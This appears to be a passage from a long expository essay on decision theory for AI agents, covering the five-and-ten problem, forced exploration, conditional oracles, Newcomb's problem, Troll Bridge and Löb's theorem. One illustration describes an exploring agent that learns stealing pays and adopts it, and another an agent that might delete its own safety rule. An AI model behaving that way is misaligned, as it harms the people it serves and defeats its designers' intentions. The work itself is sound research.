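If the agent's axioms prove only truths, it never has to carry out the threat. If it could prove that it wouldn't take the $10, it would take the $10, and its axioms would have proved a falsehood. So no such proof exists, and the spurious argument about the $10, which needed one, fails. The agent is left with the proof that derives the payoff from the universe's code, and it takes the $10.

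Benson-Tilsen gets the same effect from the order of the search. The agent first tries to prove, for each action, that it yields an infinite payoff. If the agent could prove that it wouldn't take some action, it could also prove that the action yields infinity, since anything follows from a false condition. It would then take an action it had proved it wouldn't take, which is impossible if its axioms are sound. Benson-Tilsen proves that, for this class of agents, if the designer knows only which actions and payoffs are possible, starting with a payoff at least as high as any possible one is the only search order that guarantees the best action.

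The proof assumes that the payoff depends only on the action, not on the reasoning that led to it, and that the agent can prove what each action yields. Under those assumptions, the rule completely solves the five-and-ten problem. But Benson-Tilsen is uneasy because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge, and an agent that could edit its own code might delete the rule. The rule is also hard to translate into probabilities. A probabilistic version could have the agent immediately take any action to which it assigns probability zero, but in one framework for probabilities over logical statements, this may only raise the action's probability to an infinitesimal, which is above zero but smaller than any positive real number.

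### Forced exploration

Agents that reason with probabilities need each action to have an ordinary positive probability. An agent with some doubt about its own behaviour would meet this requirement, and any real machine has reason for doubt because its hardware can fail. Demski and Garrabrant explain why this often doesn't help. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still make the usual mistake when reasoning about that 95% case. And if only a hardware fault could make the agent take an action, the agent will associate that action with the fault, as in the cosmic-ray case.

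A more active remedy is *epsilon-exploration*, in which the agent actually takes each action some of the time. Suppose a random mechanism switches the agent's choice of bill 1% of the time. The universe pays the value of whichever bill the agent takes, so e($10) = $10 and e($5) = $5. Both actions now have positive probability, so agreement fixes both counterfactual expectations, and the agent chooses the $10. It averages 0.99 × $10 + 0.01 × $5 = $9.95, so the remedy costs it five cents per decision.

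The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore. If it knew that it wasn't exploring in this round, it would again assign probability zero to the action it was about to reject. If it knew that it was exploring, it could treat exploring rounds as a separate kind of situation and learn nothing from them about other rounds. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the agent take a different action whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do, a rule close to Nesov's.

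Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, show how exploration matters for agents that learn the value of each action from rewards and increasingly take whichever action has the highest estimated value. If an agent's estimates become accurate only for the actions it keeps taking, and its behaviour settles down, those actions must be equally good, but the actions it rejected can be better. Always taking the same action meets this condition, whichever action it is. If the estimates become accurate for every action, as they can when the agent explores forever, the agent can settle only on behaviour in which each action it takes is the best one available given that behaviour. With the two bills, always taking the $5 meets the first condition but not the second.

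### Limits of agents that sometimes slip

An agent that fully understands the two bills shouldn't have to keep taking the $5. Jessica Taylor set out to fix this in *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles*. She noticed that the agent's conditional expectation for taking the $10 can be wrong only if the agent gives that action zero probability. So she considered agents that take every action with some positive probability, and built an EDT agent whose conditional expectations are the limits of theirs as that probability shrinks to zero.

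A complete model of a world that contains the agent must include the agent's own calculation, and carrying out that calculation inside the model would never end. Taylor avoids the regress with an *oracle*, an idealised device that answers questions about programs that themselves consult the oracle. She starts from a finite set of programs that can use random numbers and that always stop with an output of 0 or 1, where an output of 1 from the universe program means that the agent wins. Her definitions, in words, are these:

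- A *conditional oracle* answers questions that compare two conditional probabilities, such as whether winning is more probable given one action than given another.
- A *conditional oracle distribution* is a probability distribution over all such oracles. It is *fully mixed* if every possible oracle has a probability above zero.
- A distribution D *weakly leads to* a distribution D′ if oracles drawn from D′ correctly answer questions about D. When a question involves a condition of probability zero, any answer counts as correct.
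- D *leads to* D′ if there are fully mixed distributions that get closer and closer to D, and distributions they weakly lead to that get closer and closer to D′. D′ can also be a mixture of several such limits.
- D is *reflective* if it leads to itself.

The agent asks the oracle which of its two actions makes winning more probable, then takes that action. Requiring only that D weakly lead to itself would be too lenient. If every oracle led the agent to take the $5, the probability of taking the $10 would be zero, so any answer about taking the $10 would count as correct and the agent would keep taking the $5. The stricter condition depends on what happens when the agent takes the $10 very rarely.

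Taylor proves that "leads to" always implies "weakly leads to", so taking limits never contradicts an answer that was already determined. She also proves that the two relations coincide when D is fully mixed. She uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to prove that a reflective distribution always exists. That theorem requires convex sets, which is why her definition allows mixtures of limits.

In her theorem about the two bills, taking the $10 counts as a win and taking the $5 as a loss. Under every reflective distribution, the agent takes the $10 with probability 1. This is because in any fully mixed distribution, some oracles lead the agent to take the $10 and others lead it to take the $5, so the probability of winning is defined conditional on either action. That probability is 1 given the $10 and 0 given the $5, so every correct oracle favours the $10. This holds however rare either action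 becomes, so it also holds in the limit and in any mixture of limits.

The agent thus has a sensible value for the $5 without ever taking it. Taylor contrasts her method with three earlier approaches: imagining a small miracle that changes the action, reasoning about models of arithmetic in which false statements are true, and relying on exploration. She compares it to *trembling-hand perfect equilibrium*, in which game theorists test a strategy by supposing that every player has a small chance of making a mistake.

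Her theorem shows that limits can solve the five-and-ten problem, but not that consistency requires them. Demski asks why an agent's counterfactual expectations should equal such limits for actions it never takes. One could demand that every rational CDT agent be the limit of agents that take each action with positive probability, but he says this demand needs its own justification. The proof about a₀ shows that an agent could reject it and still meet all three requirements. The demand is therefore a fourth requirement, and Newcomb's problem shows that even adding it doesn't settle what the agent should do.

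### Newcomb's problem with exploration

Suppose a random mechanism occasionally switches the participant's choice in Newcomb's problem. She knows what she intends to choose but not whether the mechanism will switch it. The Predictor is never wrong about what it can foresee.

| What the Predictor foresees | Her intention | e(one box) | e(both boxes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her act, including any random switch | Either | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
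| Only her intention | One box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Only her intention | Both boxes | $0 | $1,000 |

The figures match those for the earlier agent that chose a mixed strategy, with the switch in place of the random draw. Both actions have positive probability in every row, so agreement fixes every counterfactual expectation. But she should take one box if the Predictor foresees the switches, and both boxes if it foresees only her intention.

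While the switches really occur, it is fair to say that these are two different problems with different answers. But the probability of a switch doesn't appear in the table, so the figures stay the same as that probability shrinks to zero. At zero, the participant always does what she intends, and both Predictors always forecast her correctly. They differ only in how they would have responded to a slip that never happens. Whether she takes one box or both depends on which kind of slip she uses when taking the limit, and she couldn't learn which to use from any record of past rounds.

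In Taylor's framework, the agent's slips come from the oracle, and whoever writes the universe program decides whether a Predictor can foresee these slips. The Predictor foresees them if it runs the agent's program with the same oracle, but not if it uses a separate draw from the same distribution.

Between these extremes, a tiny amount of foresight is enough to change the answer. Suppose the Predictor foresees a random switch with probability s and otherwise forecasts the intention. For a participant who intends to take one box:

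e(one box) = $1,000,000

e(both boxes) = s × $1,000 + (1 − s) × $1,001,000 = $1,001,000 − s × $1,000,000

Taking one box is better if s is above 0.001. If she intends to take both boxes, taking one is worth s × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000, so the threshold is the same. She should therefore take one box if the Predictor foresees two switches in a thousand, and both boxes if it foresees none.

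The usual statements of Newcomb's problem differ on random choices. According to Neal, Nozick specified in an endnote that the Predictor leaves the opaque box empty if the participant randomises. Neal notes that a similar rule against using logarithms while deliberating would seem odd. Under Nozick's rule, a participant who is built to explore always finds the opaque box empty, however rarely she explores. Her conditional expectations are therefore $0 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both, at any exploration rate above zero. Yet a participant who never explores and takes one box gets $1,000,000, so the limit as the exploration rate approaches zero gives the wrong value even for the action she takes. A Predictor that estimates a participant's habits from samples of her behaviour couldn't enforce this rule against very rare exploration, so the case may be impossible in practice, but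 the original statement of the problem includes it.

Neal also observes that the Predictor fails the accuracy condition if participants can randomise in a way it can't foresee. On that view, Newcomb's problem includes only Predictors that foresee the switches. This clarifies the definition of the problem, but a designer who adds exploration to a real agent still has to know which kind of predictor the agent will meet.

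Bell and colleagues think that a predictor that foresees only the agent's probabilities is more realistic for AI systems, because a program can act pseudo-randomly even when others know its source code. In their version, the probability that the Predictor fills the opaque box equals the agent's probability of taking one box. An agent that always takes one box earns 10 units, and an agent that always takes both earns 5. But at any fixed probability, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one, so an agent whose estimates are accurate for both actions can settle only on taking both. If its estimates need to be accurate only for the action it keeps taking, it can settle on one box. Exploration solved the five-and-ten problem by exposing a false belief about the rejected action, but here it leads the agent away from always taking one box, which earns twice as much.

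A pseudo-random program still follows a fixed rule from some starting number, so a predictor that knows both can foresee every switch. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) grants that artificial agents can arguably almost always randomise independently in practice, since an adversary would need to know more than their source code to predict them. But it objects to basing a theory of learning on this assumption, because the theory would then depend on the exceptions happening to be rare.

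### Why rare actions can mislead

An action can also have different consequences when it is an accident than when it is a habit. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that explores applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read its source code and wants a guard who won't steal. If the agent steals only as a rare random act, the interviewer may not foresee the theft, or may think one anomaly doesn't deserve punishment, so the agent learns from exploring that stealing is profitable. If it then adopts stealing as its normal behaviour, the interviewer sees this in the code and hires someone else. The agent's evidence was accurate for rare random thefts, but it didn't show what would happen if the agent stole routinely.

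An obvious response is to explore in a way that others can predict, so that the agent learns what happens when it reliably takes an action, but *Predictable Exploration* explains why this is difficult. If the agent can also predict its own exploration, the other actions return to probability zero and lose their reliable conditional expectations. Being predictable is also sometimes a mistake. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each of two players does better by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do, an agent that predictably cooperates invites betrayal and would probably learn to betray as well.

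The essay's partial solution is for the agent to choose using the beliefs it had before it finished calculating. The agent can't predict the exploration from those earlier beliefs, but another agent that calculates for longer can predict it. The drawback is that the agent decides with less intelligence than it has. The essay leaves open how early the beliefs can be and still lead to sensible choices.

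Taking limits doesn't make rare actions more representative, because whatever usually accompanies an action when it is rare can still accompany it in the limit. This is a problem for Taylor's construction when there are more than two actions. She handles three with two agents in sequence. The first either takes one action or passes control to the second, which chooses between the other two. She proves that this works for bills of $5, $10 and $15, but according to a later correction, it sometimes fails.

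Suppose the first of two agents can either stop, which guarantees that both lose, or pass control to the second, which can choose a sure win or a coin toss that wins half the time. The second agent's program has an output even when the first agent stops and control never reaches it. Suppose also that the second agent picks the sure win one time in a thousand, and that the first agent has stopped in 99% of those cases. Given that the second agent picks the sure win, the pair wins only 1% of the time. Given that it picks the coin toss, they win about half the time, so it picks the coin toss. The first agent then passes control, because a half chance of winning is better than a certain loss. If the probability of picking the sure win shrinks to zero while the 99% stays the same, the two agents end up tossing a coin even though a sure win is available.

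The agents would take the sure win if their slips had to be independent, because the first agent would then almost always have passed control whenever the second picked the sure win. But neither the agreement requirement nor Taylor's definition requires independence. Someone has to decide which slips are reasonable, and in this case that decision determines what the agents choose.

### Actions too dangerous to try

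Forced exploration is a more serious problem when one of the actions is disastrous, like pressing the world-destroying button that Permissive CDT allows an agent to leave alone. If exploration gives an agent a 0.1% chance of pressing the button each day, the chance that it will press it at least once is 63% within 1,000 days and 99% within 5,000.

A designer could make exploration less frequent over time. If the probability on day n is 0.001/n², the chance that exploration ever presses the button is less than 0.2%. But the agent will then almost certainly explore each action only a limited number of times, which may be too few for accurate estimates. If the probability is 0.001/n instead, the agent tries every action infinitely often if it survives, so it eventually presses the button with probability 1. An agent that explores only when the information seems worth the risk avoids this, but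 it has no guarantee of learning about the actions it never tries.

Taylor's agent can reject the $5 without trying it, because it has the universe's code and needs to vary only its own behaviour. The button case is different if the agent doesn't know what the button does. Suppose its world model gives even odds that the button is harmless. Imagining that it presses the button one time in a million, or in a billion, gives the action a conditional expectation, but that expectation still depends on the same even odds.

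## If the two must agree, why not simply use conditional expectations?

An agent can meet the agreement requirement by setting c(a) equal to e(a), which makes it an EDT agent. Demski's bookie can then never profit from a gap between the two. But Demski rejects this solution because of a decision problem called Troll Bridge, in which an EDT agent turns down a reward it seems able to get. He describes the problem in *Troll Bridge* and credits the results to Sam Eisenstat.

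An agent wants to get across a river. It gets +10 for crossing by the bridge and 0 for wading through the stream. A troll under the bridge will blow it up if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, and the agent then gets −10. What counts as dumb varies between versions of the problem. In the simplest version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and the agent's logic is inconsistent, meaning that it can prove a contradiction. The agent's logic is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for whole numbers. Nearly all mathematicians believe that PA is consistent. If they are right, the troll in this version never blows up the bridge, and any agent that crosses gets +10.

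### Löb's theorem

The argument that the agent refuses to cross depends on Löb's theorem, which also led the proof-searching agent to take the $5. Löb's theorem says that PA can prove "if P is provable in PA, then P is true" only for sentences P that PA can already prove.

To see why, suppose PA proves "if P is provable, then P is true". Logicians can construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P is true".

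1. Suppose L is provable. Then PA proves "if L is provable, then P is true". PA can also check the proof of L, so it proves that L is provable. Putting these together, it proves P.
2. If P is provable, then P is true, by the starting assumption.
3. So if L is provable, P is true. This is L itself, and PA has now proved it.
4. L is therefore provable, so P is true, and PA has proved that too.

If P is a contradiction, then "if P is provable, then P is true" amounts to "PA is consistent". So PA can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

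### The proof that the agent won't cross

Consider an agent that crosses the bridge if PA proves that it gets +10 for crossing, and otherwise doesn't cross. (The agent in *Troll Bridge* compares the best payoff it can prove for each action, but the argument is much the same.) Let S be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

1. Suppose PA proves S.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses. Given its code, PA must have proved that crossing pays +10.
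3. PA then proves both that crossing pays −10 and that crossing pays +10, so it proves that the agent doesn't cross.
4. But PA can check the proof mentioned in step 2 and work through the agent's code, so it also proves that the agent does cross. PA is therefore inconsistent.
5. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
6. So if PA proves S, then S is true.
7. PA can carry out steps 1 to 6 itself, so by Löb's theorem it proves S.

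If PA is consistent, it can't also prove that crossing pays +10, so the agent stays where it is.

*Troll Bridge* makes the two suppositions in the opposite order and applies Löb's theorem while still supposing that the agent crosses. A reader pointed out that the theorem doesn't generally hold under an extra supposition. The order above avoids this problem because the argument drops both suppositions before using the theorem.

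It makes sense for this agent not to cross. It acts only on proof, and it can't prove that its own logic is consistent, so it can't prove that the bridge is safe. Demski objects that the agent is certain the bridge would blow up, when it ought to be unsure. The agent also reasons as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

### Why better odds don't help

An agent that weighs risks shouldn't need a proof that crossing is safe. If it thinks there is a 1% chance that its logic is inconsistent, crossing seems to be worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8. Demski gives a second version of the problem to show that an EDT agent still refuses to cross.

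This agent gives probability 1 to whatever its logic proves and 0 to whatever its logic refutes. To keep e(a) defined, it follows a probabilistic form of Nesov's rule and immediately takes any action to which it gives probability 0. Otherwise, it takes the action with the higher conditional expectation, and it stays off the bridge if the two expectations are equal. The troll now blows up the bridge if the zero-probability rule makes the agent cross.

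Suppose again that the agent's logic proves S and that the agent crosses. If P(cross) were above zero, e(cross) would be −10, because the agent's probabilities respect proofs. Staying is worth 0, so the agent wouldn't have crossed. It must have crossed because of the zero-probability rule, so the troll blows up the bridge. S is again true if it is provable, so by Löb's theorem it is provable. The agent's conditional expectation for crossing is −10, and it stays off the bridge.

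Its confidence in its own logic makes no difference. Let ε be the probability it gives to crossing because of the rule. Having proved S, the agent is sure that it won't cross for any other reason, so P(cross) is also ε, and:

P(the bridge blows up | cross) = P(cross and the bridge blows up) / P(cross) = ε / ε = 1

Reducing ε from 1% to one in a billion makes crossing less probable, but it doesn't change what the agent expects if it crosses. The size of the loss doesn't matter either. If an explosion reduced utility by only 0.000001, the agent would still give up the chance of +10 to avoid it.

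Random exploration doesn't solve the problem. An agent that crosses at random isn't crossing because it's a good idea, so the troll punishes it too, and a similar proof works. Demski calls this a catch-22 because an agent without something like Nesov's rule can reject good actions on the basis of spurious proofs, as with the two bills, but the rule gives the troll something to punish. He also claims that an exploring agent based on logical induction might cross safely for a long time, collecting +10 on nearly every round, and then find the proof and stop. He leaves out the proof of this claim, so it has less support than the other two results.

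### Supposing an action without learning it

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski blames what he calls the inferential theory of counterfactuals. On this theory, an agent considers an action by temporarily adding it to what it knows and seeing what follows. An agent that reasons with probabilities conditions on the action, and one that reasons by proof adds the action as an axiom. Either way, an agent that has proved that crossing leads to an explosion will infer an explosion when it supposes that it crosses. The Troll Bridge argument relies only on this inference, which is valid.

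Demski's alternative keeps the two expectations equal but doesn't calculate one from the other. Suppose an agent has counterfactual expectations c(cross) = +10 and c(stay) = 0, which a proof about crossing doesn't automatically change. The agent uses c to choose, and c is defined even for actions with probability zero, so the agent doesn't need the zero-probability rule. The table shows how the argument applies to both agents.

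| Step | Agent that chooses by e | Agent whose c(cross) stays at +10 |
|---|---|---|
| Suppose its logic proves S | e(cross) = −10, if defined | e(cross) = −10, if defined, but c(cross) = +10 |
| Suppose it crosses | It can only have followed the zero-probability rule | It crossed because +10 is more than 0 |
| The troll's response | Blows up the bridge | Does nothing |
| Payoff | −10 | +10 |
| Is S true if provable? | Yes | No |

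The argument fails at the second step because the second agent has a good reason to cross, unlike the first, which could have crossed only for a dumb reason. The second agent can't infer that S is true from S being provable, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply and the agent never proves S. Its conditional expectation therefore doesn't drop to −10. The agent crosses, gets +10 and expects +10 given that it crosses, so c(cross) = e(cross).

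The two expectations differ only inside the supposition that S is provable. Demski's bookie needs a gap that the agent actually has, so it can't profit from this one. (If the troll reacts to inconsistency itself, as in the first version, and the agent gives that a 1% probability, both expectations should be 9.8.)

Troll Bridge therefore has two solutions that satisfy the agreement requirement. In one, both expectations for crossing are −10 and the agent refuses; in the other, both are +10 and it crosses. The refusing agent gives crossing the positive probability ε, so the two solutions don't come from the freedom agents have over actions with probability zero. Given a world model, the requirement fixes c(cross). But the world model includes how the agent chooses, so changing that changes the conditional expectation that c has to match.

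### A theory that Demski has described but not built

So far, the agent's two expectations agree only because the example uses numbers that make them agree. Demski wants a theory, which he calls *restrictive counterfactual decision theory* (RCDT), that explains why they would agree. Like Permissive CDT, RCDT would treat counterfactuals as basic and always choose the action that looks best according to them, but it would constrain them more.

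The constraints must guarantee that the agent eventually learns matching counterfactual and conditional expectations, at least where it gets good feedback about its utility, but they must not force the two to be equal at every moment. In particular, a proof of "if the agent does a, then X" must not force P(X | do(a)) to equal 1, because the agent would then go back to refusing to cross.

This is weaker than the agreement requirement, which applies to every decision. An RCDT agent that is still learning could have a gap that a bookie could exploit. Demski can accept this only if he judges agents by the standard of logical induction, which allows limited losses.

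Demski suggests building the theory either by finding further axioms for the counterfactuals or by replacing conditional probabilities with a special kind of bet. A bet on "an explosion, if the agent crosses" normally has two parts. One pays out if the agent crosses and the bridge explodes, and the other refunds the stake if the agent doesn't cross. If a logical inductor proves that crossing leads to an explosion, a bet on "crosses and no explosion" becomes worthless, and the conditional probability of an explosion rises to 1. Demski imagines combining the two parts into one contract that traders can't split. A trader who bought it because of the proof would profit only if the agent crossed and the bridge really exploded, so the proof alone needn't move the price.

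Demski admits in the comments that this sounds like "a huge hack". It also abandons the ratio formula even when the denominator is above zero.

Demski says in the 2021 essay that he hasn't constructed a solution. Readers later asked in the comments whether anyone had attempted the mathematics, but nobody answered there. One commenter claims to have a theory in which the agent crosses the bridge and its conditional and counterfactual expectations agree, but says that the theory isn't fully formalised and doesn't cover learning.

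In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study the related problem of when agents that maximise expected utility keep their properties over time. Löb's theorem had seriously obstructed earlier work on agents that must prove their actions meet some standard, but the paper cites Stuart Armstrong's observation that this obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Troll Bridge is harder to escape, because its second version is about an agent that reasons with probabilities.

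### Is refusing to cross a mistake?

One reader of *Troll Bridge* finds the agent's reasoning sane. If the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea. That would amount to proving its own consistency, which only an inconsistent logic can do, so the bridge would blow up and the agent should not cross. Demski reports that defenders of proof-based decision theory have gone further, arguing that the agent is right to think its action controls whether PA is consistent. He considers this the crux of the dispute over such agents.

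His own objection is that the reasoning may be circular, and he compares it to a mistake in chess. Suppose a player sees that she can force checkmate in four moves by putting her queen in danger. But she thinks that only poor players put their queens in danger, and that a poor player would bungle the next three moves. She decides against the move only because she takes it as a sign that she is bad at chess.

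Demski concedes that a dumb-looking move can be real evidence about how well someone will play next. The reasoning is circular only if the player thinks the move is dumb solely because of the predicted bad play. An agent that acts only on proof may have an independent reason to think crossing is dumb, since it can't prove that crossing is safe. An agent that weighs risks has no such reason, because it is allowed to take a good gamble. So the second version of the problem is better evidence against EDT.

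Demski also calls Troll Bridge "the real smoking lesion", because an inner fault would both make the agent act and bring about the harm. The tickle defence of EDT works in the original case because the agent can detect its urge to smoke. It doesn't help here, because a consistent agent can't prove that it is free of this fault.

Another reader suggests that −10 is the right expectation for an onlooker but the wrong one for the agent. An onlooker who knows the agent's code and sees the agent step onto the bridge should conclude that its reasoning has failed and expect an explosion. This is the cosmic-ray case, except that the fault is in the agent's logic rather than its circuits.

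A defender of EDT can reply that a properly working EDT agent never crosses, so it never finds that its expectation was wrong. This is true, but an agent with its own c(cross) = +10 faces the same troll and gets +10. If agents should be judged by how they fare, the EDT agent does worse by 10 because it refuses to cross.

### Agents that don't reason by proof

Most learning programs don't prove things about their own code. Suppose a reinforcement learner explores at random, and a troll blows up the bridge whenever the learner crosses in order to explore. If the learner starts with a low estimate of the value of crossing, it crosses only when exploring, so every attempt confirms the estimate. If it starts with a high estimate, it chooses to cross and usually gets +10.

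Demski says this isn't a real Troll Bridge problem, because the outcome depends on what the learner believed at the start. He also considers a harsher troll, which punishes the agent for crossing unless a record of safe crossings justifies it. No learner can get past this troll, because its first safe crossing would require earlier ones. He says this isn't a real Troll Bridge problem either, because nothing the agent could do would help. He reserves the name for cases where an agent refuses to cross whatever its prior, even though it seems it could simply cross.

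An agent could also reason logically without giving probability 1 to everything it proves, and this might happen to block the argument. Demski finds this unprincipled. Other things being equal, an agent that responds more fully to proofs has better beliefs and is harder for bookies to exploit, yet here it would make worse decisions.

A commenter on *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* argues more broadly that a paradox about PA may reveal little about real agents, because formal logic is brittle and no real agent has perfectly consistent beliefs. A few small errors invalidate a proof, and anything follows from one contradiction. Demski answers that proof-based agents are a simplified model whose results often carry over, and that Troll Bridge applies to any agent whose expectations respect the proofs it finds. *Troll Bridge* makes the same claim about agents with limited computing power,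 because a bounded theorem prover can still apply a form of Löb's theorem to itself. But Demski grants that this takes extra assumptions, since a limited search may not find the right proof. His case against EDT is therefore convincing for ideal reasoners but only suggestive for limited ones.

Vanessa Kosoy made a similar point from learning theory. She and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a modification of Bayesian decision theory. According to AXRP (2021), a podcast that interviewed her, it is meant for agents whose hypotheses may not include their exact environment, and for environments that can simulate what the agent will do. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Azam and colleagues, 2026) compares such agents with ordinary reinforcement learners.

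Demski had written that infra-Bayesianism doesn't respect logic in the sense Troll Bridge requires. Kosoy asked for a concrete scenario in which an infra-Bayesian agent would fail for that reason. Demski replied that he had none and wasn't claiming it would fail. He thinks such an agent might well cross, because it would eventually discard any hypothesis that kept it off the bridge. But he said this wouldn't show how an agent that does reason logically ought to think about the bridge. Kosoy suggested studying the problem with a logical version of her framework, but said she didn't know what would result.

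Their disagreement is partly about what counts as a solution. A designer who only needs a machine that crosses could be satisfied with a good guarantee about learning. Demski wants to know which counterfactuals are rational, and he argues that a capable learner probably reasons logically somewhere inside, even if logic isn't part of its learning rule. But he doesn't claim that understanding which counterfactuals are rational is likely to be necessary for building safe AI.

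### Other ways to block the proof

Scott Garrabrant conjectured that proof length could separate real consequences from spurious ones. On this view, X is a counterfactual consequence of an action a if "if the agent does a, then X" has a short proof. Eisenstat's original example, which had no troll or bridge, was a reply to this conjecture. In *a counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals*, the first action yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and the second yields 5. The agent takes the first action only if it finds a proof that doing so yields 10.

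Suppose the agent searches only for proofs up to some length. A short argument like the one about S shows that the first action would yield 0. PA can also prove that the first action would yield 10, because running the agent's code shows that it takes the second action, which makes any statement beginning "if the agent takes the first action" true. But this proof must be longer than any the agent can find, because an agent that found it would take the first action. Choosing the consequence with the shorter proof therefore gives the one that seems wrong. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tried to fix this with a different measure of distance between statements, but an update to the essay reports that Eisenstat found a counterexample to that as well. *Counterfactual Induction* builds proof length into a variant of logical induction, which gives an agent definite answers about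 impossible situations, though those answers can still be wrong.

Another approach has the agent reason about an altered copy of itself. To evaluate taking the $10 bill, the agent considers a copy that a designer has set to output "take the $10" for this one decision, and works out how much money that copy would receive. The copy really does take the $10, so the agent never has to reason from a false assumption, and the spurious proof about the two bills no longer arises.

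On the bridge, the altered copy is as safe as the agent's logic if the troll checks only whether that logic is consistent. But if the troll checks why the agent crosses, the copy has no good reason, since it crosses only because someone set its output. Causal reasoning also changes the output by hand. In Newcomb's problem, the method would favour taking both boxes if the Predictor had examined the original program, so it would bring back the gap between c and e.

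A reader of *Troll Bridge* proposes that the agent stop thinking before it reaches the harmful proof, or return to its earlier beliefs if it has gone too far. Demski answers that the proof is short, so the agent would have to stop early, when its beliefs are still unreliable. An agent that returned to exactly its earlier beliefs would find the same proof again. If it kept a note to avoid that line of thought, it might work out from the note what it had been trying to forget.

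### A troll that targets the counterfactuals

RCDT separates c(cross) from proofs about crossing, so a cleverer troll might target the separation by blowing up the bridge whenever the agent crosses while e(cross) is lower than c(cross). Demski replies that this troll would punish anyone who decides differently from EDT. EDT doesn't cross, so nobody could cross safely, and refusing to cross would no longer be a mistake.

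A commenter on *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* has a better version. Suppose the agent calculates its counterfactuals in some system of reasoning, X, and the troll blows up the bridge if X is inconsistent. If X is similar enough to PA, the original proof also works in X, and the agent refuses to cross. So for the agent to cross, X must lack some principle that PA has. The commenter asks why, if leaving out that principle is harmless, we shouldn't use the weaker logic for everything and do without separate counterfactuals.

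Demski answers that X should be very weak, because counterfactuals may violate logic. He wants most of the agent's thinking to respect logic fully, and only its choice of action to depend less on it. This explains why there should be two systems, but it makes it harder to say how the agent should arrive at its counterfactuals. An agent that can't doubt that crossing pays +10 would get across this bridge, but it would also walk onto one that really was mined. Demski replies that counterfactuals should come from experience, so that an agent that has safely crossed many similar bridges expects to cross the next one safely.

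He agrees that a serious worry remains. Even a system with no built-in logic could come to believe something like PA strongly enough to become vulnerable again, and he thinks the wrong starting beliefs could make an RCDT agent vulnerable in this way. He says he is defining rationality broadly enough to permit crossing, not blocking Troll Bridge problems. He doesn't propose a theory that would make refusing to cross irrational.

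## Does learning from repeated decisions settle it?

An agent that refuses to cross the bridge and an agent that crosses it can both be consistent. Demski replied that counterfactuals should come from experience. An agent that faces similar decisions many times can try an action and compare the result with what it expected. But in each round it sees only the result of the action it chose. What it can learn about c(a) depends on which actions it tries, and on whether the result of trying an action helps predict what that action would have done in rounds where it chose another.

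### A disagreement as a reason to experiment

Demski conjectures that an agent's counterfactual expectations will converge to its conditional expectations if three things are true. The agent must be farsighted, so that later rounds matter to it. It must get good enough feedback to tell how well an action went. And it must believe that no action is a trap, meaning an action that does damage the agent can never repair.

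His reason is that a gap between the two expectations is worth investigating. Suppose action b reliably yields 7. The agent's world model gives e(a) = 10, but in its counterfactual reasoning the agent is 90% sure that a would yield 4 and only 10% sure that it would yield 10. So c(a) = 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 10 = 4.6, and trying a once loses 7 − 4.6 = 2.4 on average. But the agent has a 10% chance of finding an action that yields 3 more than b in every later round, an expected gain of 0.3 per round. The expected gain exceeds the loss if more than eight rounds remain after the experiment. If c(a) were too high instead, the agent would need no special reason to experiment, because it would take a anyway and get less than it expected. Either way, it keeps taking a until the two expectations agree.

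This argument can fail if the agent thinks an action might be a trap. Suppose it also sees a 5% chance that taking a ends all later payoffs, and lowers the probability that a pays 4 to 85%. Each later round is then worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.85 × 7 = 6.95 on average if the agent experiments and 7 if it doesn't. The experiment isn't worthwhile however long the future is, so c(a) may differ from e(a) forever. Demski accepts this. An agent that expects traps, or cares little about the future, shouldn't learn by deliberate experiment. Its world model will then have little evidence about a, so it has no strong reason to move c(a) towards e(a). But he would still be sceptical of an agent that claimed the two differ, because he thinks no well-informed agent ends up in that position. He is tempted to build the equality into the agent's starting beliefs, but worries that this would make the agent vulnerable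 to Troll Bridge again.

The conjecture has no proof yet. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski describes two results he would like to have. The weaker one would assume that the agent is almost certain, correctly, that there are no traps. The stronger one would assume nothing about the agent's beliefs and show that only a belief in traps can stop it from exploring enough. Kosoy comments that the absence of traps is clearly enough in some settings. For instance, if time is divided into episodes that don't affect each other, and the agent has finitely many hypotheses, a standard algorithm can treat each hypothesis like a slot machine and learn which one pays best. *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (2008) also identifies traps as the main difficulty, at least for countable classes of environments. It proves that one policy can do as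 well as possible in every environment of such a class if all of them are "value-stable", which means, roughly, that an agent can recover from its mistakes.

An agent can't safely experiment to find out whether there are traps, so a wrong belief about them is harmful. Aryal and colleagues tested this with agents that repeatedly chose between two levers. One lever gave a reward of 1 with probability 70% and the other with probability 30%, but in risky worlds the better lever also carried a chance of losing 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent that started out believing only 1% were risky kept pulling the dangerous lever, and its catastrophe rate was 65%. The rate was 4% for an infra-Bayesian agent, which prepared for whichever kind of world was worse, and also for a Bayesian agent that started with the correct 99%. When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent fell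 short of the best policy by a median of 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct prior. Caution therefore doesn't replace knowledge about traps, some of which Demski suggests a human supervisor could supply.

### Two hypotheses about the same boxes

Demski thinks a learning result for Permissive CDT would probably also need to assume that the environment isn't Newcomb-like. He calls a problem Newcomb-like exactly when CDT and EDT differ on it. The result would then be much less impressive, because the assumption excludes the cases in which anyone doubted that the two expectations would converge.

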